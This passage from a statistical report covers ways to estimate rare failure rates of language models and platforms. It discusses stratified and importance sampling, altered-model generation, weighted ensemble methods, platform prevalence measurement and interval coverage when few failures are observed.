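Robust active inference moves towards uniform sampling when the scores look unreliable. Its MSE was lower than a uniform control's on 18 of the 19 systems, but lower than the stratified reference's on only four. The published ratios imply that the uniform control's MSE was 12% to 32% higher than the reference's, so the control was fairly easy to beat.

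A standard version of active inference, stopped at the label budget, beat the reference on seven systems. The robust version controls only the expected number of labels and used more than 250 in about 48% of runs, but accounting for the extra labels didn't change either count. It also lost to the reference on all eight preference tests. The robust version applied the correction at full strength, so a tuned correction might have done somewhat better.

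Score-based quotas had lower error on most systems, but proportional quotas were better at identifying the best system. With 250 labels per system, proportional quotas identified the best of the 19 in 99.1% of simulations, compared with 97.2% for score-based quotas. With 100 labels, the rates were 89.9% and 85.8%.

The best system was one of the two that had used AutoAIS to choose their evidence, so score-based quotas made its estimate much worse, although they improved the estimates for most systems. The quotas also affected the overall results across pairs of systems in another way. They reduced how much sampling error cancels when reviewers check the same questions for both systems.

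Some adaptive designs ranked the systems well. One averaged pilot-based and score-based quotas and pooled the labels. It identified the best system 99.4% of the time and put fewer pairs of systems in the wrong order than proportional quotas did. A team comparing models could reasonably prefer this design, as long as they didn't use the ordinary intervals with it.

### Why the reference is weak when failures are rare

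None of these tests involved rare failures. People rejected between 28.6% and 74.0% of answers, depending on the question-answering system, so reviewing 250 answers chosen uniformly at random would turn up about 70 to 185 failures. In the running example, reviewing 500 outputs chosen the same way would turn up half a failure on average. The preference tests measured which of two answers people liked better, which isn't a rare event either.

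The gain from proportional quotas has a simple approximation when *p* is small. They remove the variation between strata, which equals Σ *sⱼfⱼ*² − *p*². Dividing by the total variance, which is about *p*, gives

share of variance removed ≈ Σ (*sⱼfⱼ*/*p*) × *fⱼ*

The share of all failures that fall in stratum *j* is *sⱼfⱼ*/*p*, so the fraction by which proportional quotas reduce the MSE is roughly the failure rate of the stratum that contains a typical failure. The MSE would halve only if a typical failure were in a stratum where about half the outputs are failures. In the example, most failures are in a group where only 8% of outputs are failures, so proportional quotas reduce the MSE by about 6%.

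Ten equal strata would do even worse. The 1,000 flagged and 9,000 doubtful outputs would exactly fill the top stratum, which would contain 98 failures and get 50 reviews. The MSE would be only 0.9% lower than with uniform sampling.

Keeping the grader's three groups as strata helps only if the quotas are unequal. Under proportional quotas, the flagged group gets five of the 500 reviews because it makes up 1% of the pool, but it accounts for 79% of the remaining variance. Neyman quotas would cut the MSE by 87%. For the 19 question-answering systems, perfect quotas would have saved between 7.8% and 69.3%. Unequal quotas therefore provide nearly all the benefit of stratifying when failures are rare, and are a useful refinement when failures are common.

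The finding about correction does seem to carry over. In the example, correction lowers the MSE by only about 1% once the team has chosen the outputs by the square-root rule.

The pilot rule would work badly because it returns to proportional quotas whenever a stratum shows no variation. If the grader gave every cleared output the same score, this would happen after almost every pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) avoids estimating zero variation by reviewing ten outputs per stratum and adding half a success and half a failure to each count. In the example, such a pilot would usually find at most one failure, and the final standard error would be about 0.09 percentage points, nearly double that under Neyman quotas.

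### Evidence from pools with fewer errors

More elaborate methods have done much better than proportional quotas where errors are rarer. In Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's tests on handwritten digits, where about 1% of the classifier's answers were wrong, proportional quotas by predicted digit did no better than random sampling, and adapting the quotas hardly helped. Adaptive importance sampling cut the MSE by a factor of 10.3 with 100 labels, compared with 7.8 for the fixed version, and by a factor of 12.8 with 1,400 labels. Strata based on the classifier's confidence might have narrowed the gap, since the predicted digit is only weakly related to whether the prediction is wrong.

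Marchant and Rubinstein did use 256 strata based on scores, with proportional quotas. When they estimated accuracy, methods that favoured informative items cut the MSE by a factor of ten or more on three of the seven pools. The published F1 scores imply that the classifiers made at most about 68 mistakes in 53,753 pairs, 10 in 149,747 and 2 in 53,946. With error rates of 0.13% or less, this is the closest existing test to the example. But deciding whether two database records match is a much narrower task than judging a biology protocol, and the classifiers' scores may have predicted their mistakes better.

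### What an equivalent experiment would need

A direct repeat of the October study at a 0.1% failure rate would need a fully labelled pool. At the $75 per review assumed earlier, labelling 100,000 outputs would cost $7.5 million. Experts would also have to recheck every reported failure, because false reports could easily outnumber real failures.

Researchers could also test the sampling methods without paying for new labels by making failures rare in existing data. About 10,000 of the 19,000 answers in the question-answering collection were supported by their evidence. Keeping all of these and a random ten of the unsupported ones would give a pool with a failure rate of 0.1%, and researchers could repeat this with different sets of ten. However, these failures might be easier for a grader to spot than those that remain after a developer has trained and filtered a model.

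The stratified design used for comparison should have unequal quotas and a minimum for every stratum, because proportional quotas would be too easy to beat. Budgets should be below 1% of the pool. Each method also needs far more than a few hundred simulated reviews, because under Neyman quotas in the example, much of the variance comes from the rare samples that contain a cleared failure, and 250 simulations would include only about one such sample. For designs fixed in advance, researchers can calculate the MSE exactly from the full set of labels, but adaptive designs would take tens of thousands of runs. Some of those runs should use a grader that has cleared a large cluster of failures, since a method can look excellent in every other test and still miss those failures.

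## Can rare failures be generated more often, then weighted back?

So far the team has had to look for failures in a pool of outputs that the system had already written. If the team can run the model itself, it can generate outputs from an altered model or altered prompts so that failures are common, then give each output a weight that undoes the change. This is the importance sampling used earlier on a fixed pool, now applied when the outputs are generated. It can reduce the number of outputs needed by a factor of ten or more, but it can also miss most of the failure rate without any sign of trouble.

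### The generation weight

Write *P*(*x*) for the probability that the real model writes output *x* in answer to a given prompt, and *Q*(*x*) for the probability that the altered model writes it. The team draws *n* outputs from the altered model and gives each one the *generation weight* *wᵢ* = *P*(*xᵢ*)/*Q*(*xᵢ*). The estimated failure rate is

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ *yᵢwᵢ*

On average, the *Q*(*x*) cancels and leaves the sum of *P*(*x*) over all failing outputs, which is the real model's failure rate on that prompt. This holds if the altered model can write every failure the real model can. A language model gives each next token (a word fragment) a probability, and the team multiplies these probabilities to get *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*). A developer has these numbers for its own models, but an outside tester of a commercial model often doesn't.

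Suppose the real model fails on 0.1% of its answers to one prompt. It gives the bad answer A 0.08% of the time and the bad answer B 0.02% of the time. An altered model gives A 40% of the time and B 2% of the time. The weights are 0.0008/0.4 = 0.002 for A and 0.0002/0.02 = 0.01 for B. In 500 outputs, the team expects 200 As and 10 Bs, so the estimate is

(200 × 0.002 + 10 × 0.01)/500 = 0.001

The standard error is 0.007 percentage points, a relative error of 7%. Ordinary sampling would need about 192,000 outputs to do as well.

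Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance in a way that shows what makes a good altered model. If a share *r* of its outputs are failures, then

(relative error)² = (1/*n*) × [(1 + *D*)/*r* − 1]

*D* measures how uneven the weights are among the failures. It is zero when the altered model makes every failure more likely by the same factor. In the example, *r* is 0.42, and *D* is about 0.5 because the altered model favours A over B.

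### Altering the model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

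For each request, Angell and colleagues then drew 1,000 weighted outputs from an altered model and compared the estimated failure rate with the rate in 10,000 ordinary outputs. Most of the estimates agreed with the ordinary rate. The researchers report that weighting needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and that 500 were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. The evidence is weakest at those low rates, because 10,000 ordinary outputs contain only one such failure on average, which gives the measured rate a relative error of about 100%. The comparison also left out requests with no failures among the ordinary outputs.

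An estimate for one prompt does not reliably predict the failure rate for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to provoke failures. For one request to the model Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A team estimating the failure rate in use therefore has to sample prompts from real use as well as outputs.

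Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, such as a particular word appearing in the next 50 tokens, because they could calculate the true probabilities precisely. On the small model GPT-2, for events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, their method needed about 1,100 outputs to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Even including the time spent training the altered model, their method took less than 1/800 of the computing time.

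For more common events, that training takes more computing time than it saves. When the event was three common words appearing in a set order, which happened 0.26% of the time, the method needed one-twelfth as many outputs but about 59 times as much computing. A team short of experts might accept that trade. But the training also relies on an automatic check of whether each output contains the event, and the single-word tests used 38,400 training outputs, more than experts could label.

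### Moving effort between unfinished outputs

*Weighted ensemble sampling* uses only the real model, which starts many outputs at once. A program pauses them at intervals, copies some of the promising ones and drops some of the others.

Suppose 100 outputs are in progress, each with a weight of 0.01. At the first stop, four look as though they may fail. The program copies members of that group at random until there are 50, and randomly cuts the other group from 96 to 50. Each group keeps its total weight, so the suspect outputs now have a weight of 0.04/50 = 0.0008 each and the others 0.96/50 = 0.0192. If five suspect outputs and none of the others end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%.

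Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) prove in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, but bad groups raise the variance. In one test, a model with 33 million parameters wrote toxic text in about one in 80,000 children's stories. Each run used 14,336 stories. The best grouping used the model's internal state early on and a toxicity score later. Compared with ordinary sampling, it made the variance 2.2 times lower, while random groups made it more than five times higher. Even with the best grouping, a single run had a relative error of about 160%.

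Liu and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' method on this prompt. The published spread of its estimates implies a variance about 1.6 times that of ordinary sampling, far from a tenfold saving. That figure is rough because it comes from only forty runs, and the story model is tiny. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 outputs per run, weighted ensemble sampling gave estimates closer to the reference than Angell and colleagues' method did for three kinds of harmful request. But for the two kinds with failure rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, the weighted ensemble estimates varied at least as much as estimates from ordinary sampling would be expected to. Weighted ensemble sampling improved on ordinary sampling only for the third kind, which had a failure rate of 0.25%.

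Weighted ensemble outputs are easier to reuse than those from altered models when the criteria change, as they often do once experts start reading. Liu and colleagues collected samples for one definition of toxicity and then widened the definition, which raised the true rate from 0.0044% to 0.029%. Three of the four weighted ensemble estimates from the old samples were within about 2% of the new rate, and the fourth was 14% too high. The estimates from altered models were about 60% too low because those models had concentrated on the original kind of failure.

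### Altering the prompts

The team can also leave the model unchanged and sample prompts that tend to cause failures more often. The weight is then the prompt's usual probability divided by its altered probability. The team sets both probabilities, so it doesn't need the model's token probabilities.

Kim and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems that had blanks for names and numbers, giving about 100,000 versions of each problem. They first chose the values uniformly at random, checked the answers, made the values that appeared in wrong answers more likely, and repeated this ten times. The method works because failures cluster around particular values. In one problem, 82% of the wrong answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions where one fraction was 2/7.

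The 156-fold saving mentioned earlier is exceptional. Across the 17 published combinations of model and problem with the most votes per answer, the median saving is 4.6-fold when a tenth of the draws are uniform. The 156-fold saving came from majority votes over 16 runs, and it fell to 2.75-fold with eight runs and 1.06-fold with four. More votes remove occasional slips and leave the mistakes that a model makes every time. Experts who read single outputs would see the slips too, so their savings would probably be smaller.

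Learning the prompts also takes many labels. Kim and colleagues checked at least 500 answers in each of the ten rounds, which is ten times the expert budget in the running example. They could do so only because they had an answer key.

A search for bad prompts may find none for the rarest failures. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs that small models produce for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random prompts. Prompt searches often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as zero. Methods that work on the model's internal state avoided many of these zeros, but the best of these methods depended on whether underestimates or overestimates counted as worse.

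### A pool rich in failures for experts to read

An altered model can also supply a pool for expert review. Suppose it writes *M* outputs, and the team reviews output *i* with inclusion probability *πᵢ*. The estimate is

estimate = (1/*M*) × Σ *yᵢ* × *wᵢ*/*πᵢ*, summed over the reviewed outputs

The *combined weight* is the generation weight, *wᵢ*, which corrects for the altered model, times the review weight, 1/*πᵢ*, which corrects for the outputs that nobody read. If the team has also altered the prompts, it multiplies by the prompt's weight.

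Suppose the altered model from the earlier example writes 10,000 outputs and experts review a random 500, or one in 20. Each A they find counts as 0.002 × 20 = 0.04 failures, and each B as 0.2. If they find 200 As and 10 Bs, the estimated total is 8 + 2 = 10 failures per 10,000 ordinary outputs, or 0.1%. At that rate, 500 ordinary outputs would contain half a failure on average, while this sample contains 210, which also gives developers plenty of examples to fix.

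Random review isn't the best choice here. The argument behind the square-root rule now gives chances of review proportional to

*wᵢ* × √*pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is again the estimated probability that output *i* is a failure. An output with a generation weight of 1.7 and a 1% chance of being a failure should get 85 times the chance of review of an obvious failure with a weight of 0.002. Experts gain little precision by confirming obvious failures that the altered model writes constantly. They gain more from doubtful outputs that the real model is likely to write.

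### Failures that the altered model doesn't write

If the altered model gives the bad answer B only once in 100,000 outputs, B's weight is 20, and 99.5% of samples of 500 contain no B. Those samples still contain about 200 As, all with the same small weight, so the team would report a rate of about 0.08% with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.09%, which excludes the true rate of 0.1%. In the remaining samples, one B adds four percentage points to the estimate. The standard error across repeated samples is 0.28 percentage points, twice that of ordinary sampling.

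The team can cap the weights by drawing some of the outputs from the real model, as with a fixed pool. If half the outputs come from each model and the weights are based on the mixed probabilities, no weight exceeds 2 and the standard error falls to 0.09 percentage points. But most samples would still contain no B.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, observed this problem in code. They trained versions of the model Qwen3-8B to write more secure code and wanted to know how often those versions still wrote insecure code. ALE picks an altered model without using labels, then labels 1,024 of its outputs. From this batch, it estimates the altered model's failure rate and how quickly that rate falls as the alteration weakens. It then extends this trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale to estimate the failure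 rate of the model being tested. The same batch also gives an ordinary weighted estimate as a check.

Of 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. The table compares some of the estimates for whole functions with the direct counts, and a ratio of 1 means they agree.

| Share of the real model's failures that also appear in the altered sample | Direct failure rate | Extrapolated ÷ direct | Weighted ÷ direct |
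|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 61% | 0.11% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 0.019% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the top row, the weighted estimate is about 1% of the true rate. Weighting was better than extrapolation where the altered model produced nearly all the right failures. Extrapolation isn't guaranteed to be unbiased, since the trend may bend before it reaches the real model. A team can't check the first column before choosing a method, because it comes from the direct counts, which took up to about 200,000 outputs each.

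A stronger alteration can make this worse even as it produces more failures. In a separate test on short expressions, Reichherzer and colleagues moved the altered model further from the real one. The median error was a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. A single piece of code had supplied 99.1% of that estimate under a milder alteration, but it did not appear among the 1,024 outputs of the stronger one. Yang and colleagues warn that roughly equal weights across the observed failures do not rule out such an error, because those weights carry no information about failures that nobody has seen.

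### Long outputs

An output's weight is the product of the ratios between the two models' probabilities for each token, so small differences between the models compound. Suppose the two probabilities typically differ by 10% at each token, at random and independently. Over 50 tokens, the uneven weights raise the number of outputs needed by a factor of about 1.6 (e^0.5). Over 1,000 tokens, the factor is about 22,000 (e^10).

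Angell and colleagues reduce the problem by letting the real model write the later part of each output, so every ratio there is 1. They also mix the two models' probabilities at each token. With an equal mixture, no single ratio can exceed 2, but the ratios multiply, so the weight of a 50-token output could in principle reach 2⁵⁰. Drawing whole outputs from the real model limits the weight much more tightly.

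Yang and colleagues' outputs were 10 to 50 tokens long, and the code completions in the ALE tests were also short. The agent logs that biologists graded for RAND could be tens of thousands of tokens long, so a method that works on a short function could easily fail on one of these logs.

### When software decides what counts as a failure

None of these studies used expert labels. Angell and colleagues used language models as judges, Liu and colleagues used classifiers, and the others mostly used answer keys, code tests or keyword searches.

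Weighting corrects for the altered model but not for wrong labels. If a grader rejects 1% of acceptable outputs, the team would still estimate a true failure rate of 0.1% as about 1.1%, as it would with an ordinary sample. Generating more outputs would not remove this error.

One code test in the ALE study shows that an automatic label can be misleading. The task was to write a function that reads a settings file without running any code hidden in it. Direct sampling of two versions of the model gave 13 failures in 150,000 outputs, and these are the reference counts in the second and third rows of the table. All 13 functions used the safe way of reading the file, but they failed the test because they didn't catch an error when given a malicious file. An expert asked to count unsafe file reading would probably have rejected none of them.

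An expert can read thirteen outputs in an afternoon. When there are many more, a second reader should start with the rejected outputs that have the largest weights. If readers wrongly rejected 1% of the acceptable outputs in the example, a sample of 500 would contain about three false failures, each with a weight of about 1.7. The 210 real failures have weights of 0.01 or less, so the three false failures, which matter most, would be at the top of the list.

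## How have online services measured rare violations with human reviewers?

Video sites and social networks have measured rare failures for years. At the end of 2024, 0.08% to 0.09% of YouTube views were of videos that broke the site's rules, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. That is close to the 0.1% in the example. Because people can't review everything, YouTube, Meta and Pinterest label a sample and repeat the measurement every quarter or every day. OpenAI has published similar rates for signs of distress among ChatGPT users, but with much less detail about its method.

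### Items, views or people

The services differ in what they count. Yi Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) explains that YouTube can count uploads, which gives every video the same weight, or views, which weights each video by its share of all views. Pinterest counts views of the images and videos people share, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives shares of weekly users and of messages.

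Measuring failures as a share of views instead of outputs can change the rate a great deal. Suppose the 100,000 outputs in the example are answers on public web pages, where 1,000 popular answers get 1,000 views each and the rest get one view each. The 100 failures are 0.1% of outputs, but they make up 0.009% of views if none of them is popular and 0.46% if five are.

Suppose 2,000 people receive 50 outputs each, and 100 of those 100,000 outputs are failures. If the failures fall at random, about 98 people (4.9%) get at least one. If each affected person gets ten, only ten people (0.5%) are affected. A small sample of single outputs can't distinguish these cases, because it rarely includes two outputs from the same person. Dobi and colleagues suggest sampling users first and then some of each sampled user's views, but they have not built this yet.

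Counting views makes sense when harm grows with the audience. A dangerous laboratory protocol can cause harm even if only one person reads it, so a team worried about such protocols should probably count outputs or people.

### How YouTube samples videos

YouTube scores every video with a classifier and uses earlier reviews to estimate what share of the videos with a given score break the rules. It then samples videos with probability proportional to their views times the square root of that share, which is the square-root rule applied to views. People review the sampled videos, and YouTube weights the results to correct for the unequal probabilities.

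Liu reports that this more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and made the confidence interval over 30% narrower. Narrowing it that much by enlarging the sample instead would take about twice as many labels.

The classifier's scores were usually not real probabilities, because engineers often train such classifiers on data with extra violations added. YouTube can use past labels to convert scores into probabilities, either by fitting a smooth curve or by sorting the scores into a few buckets. But a low-scoring bucket with no past violations would get no further reviews, just as a group with no failures in a pilot would get none. A curve avoids this by extrapolating from higher scores.

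People who upload forbidden videos also learn to avoid the classifier, which makes old labels misleading. Liu recommends giving recent labels more weight and drawing 10% to 50% of the sample without regard to the classifier's score.

Late reviews can bias the estimate too. Suppose the team in the example draws 500 outputs by the square-root rule. By the deadline, the experts have read all the flagged ones but only half of the others, or 313 in total. If the team divides the weighted failures by 313, the estimate averages 0.144% instead of 0.1%. Liu corrects this with *post-stratification*, which treats the score groups as strata and applies the stratified estimate to the finished reviews. This brings the average back to 0.1% if the unfinished outputs in each group are no worse than the finished ones. If failures take longer to confirm, as they well might, the team has to wait for the missing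 reviews.

When YouTube retrains the classifier, a video's score can change and move it into a different group. This happens less often with a few broad groups, which makes it easier to combine samples drawn under different versions of the classifier.

Liu assumed that reviewers never make mistakes, and left for later posts how to account for reviewer mistakes and how to measure several policies from one sample. The earlier formula for estimating two rates from the same reviews is one way to measure several policies, but the more common violation would then largely determine which videos get reviewed. Pinterest sets a separate label budget for each policy.

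### Comparing one quarter with the next

YouTube (2021) began publishing its *Violative View Rate* in April 2021, having tracked it since 2017. The rate is the share of views that go to videos breaking YouTube's rules, excluding spam. Google puts it at 0.63% to 0.72% for the last quarter of 2017, about eight times the rate at the end of 2024. Google doesn't give the sample size. If the 2017 range is a 95% interval, it is as precise as an estimate from a uniform sample of roughly 100,000 to 160,000 views.

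Changes in the rate don't always mean that people saw more or fewer bad videos. Google warns that the rate will rise if the rules expand, and YouTube attributes a slight increase in early 2025 to a stricter policy on online gambling. Google also keeps improving its method. The rate fell from about 0.2% to 0.1% between the second and third quarters of 2021, with no explanation in the published table.

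Changes in how reviewers are trained or work can also change the measured rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives a similar explanation for a rise in violent content on Facebook.

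According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026 because language models helped to enforce the rules. But some of the fall may come from a change in measurement, since Meta had announced in March that AI tools would also help to measure prevalence from the next report onwards.

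A review team can check whether its reviewers' standards have changed by mixing old outputs into each new batch without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If reviewers now reject more of the old outputs than they did before, their standards have become stricter. The old outputs should include borderline cases, because reviewers will keep agreeing about the obvious ones.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

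Pinterest has run its system every day for more than a year. For each policy, it works as follows.

1. List every item that had at least one view that day, with its number of views and a risk score from the models that help enforce the rules. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median.
2. Give each item a *sampling weight* equal to its views times its score, after adding a small constant to the score so that no item is excluded.
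3. Draw a random number *U* between 0 and 1 for each item, calculate −ln(*U*) divided by the sampling weight, and keep the items with the smallest results. Items with large weights tend to get small results. The program can do this in one pass through the data.
4. Send the selected items to a language model with the policy and instructions. It returns a label, a reason and a confidence level.
5. Estimate the share of views that went to violations.
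6. Publish the estimate with a 95% interval, and store each item's views by country and by part of the app. Staff can then calculate rates for those groups from the same sample.

If item *i* had *Cᵢ* views and a chance *qᵢ* of selection on each draw, the estimate is

estimate = Σ (*Cᵢyᵢ*/*qᵢ*) / Σ (*Cᵢ*/*qᵢ*)

Pinterest samples content in proportion to its score, but Dobi and colleagues also tried raising the score to different powers. They used synthetic data with a violation rate of about 0.5% and 10,000 labels. Compared with ignoring the score, a power of 1 made the interval around the estimate 46% narrower, and a power of 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. A power of 4 made it 2.9 times wider than a power of 1, because a few very large weights dominated the estimate.

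These results fit the square-root rule. In the invented data, the chance of a violation rises with roughly the 4.5th power of the score when the score is low, so the square-root rule would use a power of about 2.25. A team must therefore know how its scores relate to the real probability of a violation before it can choose the power.

Dobi and colleagues keep the violation rates confidential, but their other figures give a rough minimum. A 5% detectable change for policy C implies a daily relative error of about 3.3%. An error that small requires at least 900 violations among the 10,000 labels, or 9%. Using scores had raised the share of violations in the sample 10.8-fold, so without scores the share would have been at least 0.8%, which is also the minimum share of views that went to violations. The last column applies this calculation to all three policies, assuming that the letters refer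 to the same policies throughout.

| Policy | Labels a day | Increase in violations found by using scores | Smallest change detectable between two weeks | Implied minimum violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0-fold | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| B | 100,000 | 11.4-fold | 6.5% | 0.05% |
| C | 10,000 | 10.8-fold | 5.0% | 0.8% |

So violations of policy C, which needs the fewest labels, are at least eight times as common as failures in the example. The detectable changes are also best cases. Dobi and colleagues say that daily swings in many policy areas come less from sampling error than from inconsistent labelling and changes in what people post, neither of which more labels would fix.

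### Checking the language model against people

Before Pinterest launches a measurement, it compares the model's labels with majority votes of three human reviewers and with labels from policy specialists. After launch, people keep checking a random part of the daily sample. Pinterest draws this part using the same selection probabilities as the daily sample, because test items chosen for convenience could give the wrong error rates.

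Dobi and colleagues compared a majority vote of three language models with one trained reviewer who was not a specialist. On one policy, the models caught a share of violations 5 percentage points lower than the reviewer did, but the share of acceptable items they wrongly rejected was also 2.7 points lower. On another policy, both differences were below one point. Using language models cut the cost per thousand labels by about 95%, though Dobi and colleagues don't give prices in dollars. Labels came back within a day instead of days or weeks.

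The model's false alarms inflate a low rate, just as experts' false alarms do. If the model catches a share *r* of violations and wrongly rejects a share *f* of acceptable items, then

measured rate = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

With a true rate of 0.1%, *r* = 90% and *f* = 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the truth. Solving for *p* gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*:

*p* = (measured rate − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

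Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when *f*, the share of acceptable items the model wrongly flags, reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and people's gets close to the smallest detectable change. If the measured rate is 0.1%, *f* would have to be below 0.01% to stay under the first threshold. By the rule of three, people would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen acceptable items and find no false alarms to show this.

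Rechecking every reported violation, as with expert reviews, would cost much less. Pinterest does part of this when the violation rate jumps unexpectedly, sending the violations that most affect the estimate to specialists before accepting the change as real.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users showed signs of three kinds of distress.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
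|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports 800 million weekly users, so the percentages in the first column equal about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

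These rates measure distress among users, not bad answers by the model. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can significantly change such low rates, and that its estimates might "change materially". It also said that it had to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the conversations.

OpenAI didn't say how many users or messages it examined, how it selected them, whether people or software labelled them, how accurate the labels were, or how uncertain the estimates are. This makes the 0.07% hard to interpret. Suppose it is the share of users that a detection system flagged, and that the system catches 80% of real cases. The true rate would be 0.075% if the system wrongly flags one user in 10,000, but 0.025% if it wrongly flags one in 2,000.

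In a separate task, psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and found that the new GPT-5 model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgements. If two graders make mistakes independently and equally often, each is wrong 13% to 18% of the time. Agreement on ordinary conversations would probably be higher.

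The clinicians' grades can't show how often the model fails in real use, because the conversations were chosen to be hard. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the same warning about its automatic tests, in which the new model failed 7% of the mental health cases and its predecessor failed 73%. OpenAI also estimated that undesirable responses to mental health conversations had fallen by 65% in real use, but it didn't publish the rate before or after.

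The October 2025 estimates seem to be the latest. OpenAI published a report on teenagers a year later, but the figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) measure time spent, not distress.

### When each label takes an expert's time

The team in the example can copy most of these designs, but with far fewer labels. At the earlier figures of $90 and 0.6 expert hours per label, Pinterest's smallest daily budget of 10,000 labels would cost $900,000 and take 6,000 expert hours.

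A service could let a language model do most of the labelling and use a few expert labels to correct the result. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* describes how the job site did this. A language model labelled about 4,000 records and put 56.4% of them in the category of interest. People checked about 100 records, and the Rogan-Gladen correction raised the estimate to 66.6%, with a 95% interval of 47.9% to 85.3%. That was precise enough for Indeed to decide what to work on next.

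The same correction would fail in the example, where the grader wrongly flags 0.92% of acceptable outputs. If experts estimated that share by checking 500 random acceptable outputs, the corrected failure rate would have a standard error of at least 0.54 percentage points. If experts instead labeled a uniform random sample of 500 outputs and the grader wasn't used, the standard error would be 0.14 points.

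The team also can't reliably detect small changes over time. If it reviews 500 outputs each quarter using the square-root rule, the failure rate would have to rise roughly fourfold between two quarters for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Averaging four quarters would cut the relative error from 49% to about 25%, but a bad quarter might not show up in the yearly average. If the model, the grader or the review criteria changed during the year, the team should keep each quarter's selection chances and labels separate so it can still calculate a rate for each version.

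## How sure can one be when reviewers find few failures or none?

An unbiased estimate can still mislead anyone who has only one sample. Under the Neyman quotas, about 0.4% of samples include a cleared failure, which then counts as 466. The other samples give an estimate of zero cleared failures, so no single sample gives an estimate near the true total of two.

### Why the usual interval fails

Suppose the team finds ten failures, all in the flagged stratum, and estimates a rate of 0.081%. The usual standard error is calculated from the failure rate observed in each stratum, so the doubtful and cleared strata, where reviewers found no failures, add nothing to it. It comes to 0.024 percentage points, half the true 0.049. Two standard errors either side of the estimate gives an interval of about 0.03% to 0.13%.

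This interval contains the true rate of 0.1%, but over repeated samples only about 86% of such intervals would, rather than the intended 95%. Nearly all the others would be too low. If the grader had cleared 50 failures instead of two, only about 55% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

For a uniform sample, *Some Remarks on Sprop* notes that coverage can be as low as *n*/*N*, the share of the pool reviewed, when the pool contains a single failure. A sample of 500 from 100,000 would include that failure 0.5% of the time, and otherwise the interval would run from zero to zero.

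Lawyers face a similar problem when they search millions of documents for evidence. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) examines how to estimate the share of relevant documents that a search has found. If a sample of the remaining documents contains no relevant ones, the usual method puts that share at 100%, with no margin of error. In simulations modelled on legal searches, the usual 95% intervals contained the true share only 86% of the time on average.

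A common adjustment adds two imaginary relevant documents and two imaginary irrelevant ones to each sample. In Webber's simulations of legal document searches, it lowered coverage to 83% because it overstated how many relevant documents the search had missed. In the example, the same adjustment would give an estimate of about 914 failures in the cleared stratum, when there are actually two.

Drawing from several strata doesn't solve the problem either. *Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, 2024) gives an example with two equal strata in which 99% of the values are about 0.505 and 1% are zero, so the true mean is 0.5. In a sample of 50 values from each stratum, there is a 37% chance of getting no zeros. All the sampled values are then the same, and a standard t-test leads to the wrong conclusion that the mean is above 0.5. The test's false positive rate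 is therefore at least 37%, although it is designed to be at most 5%.

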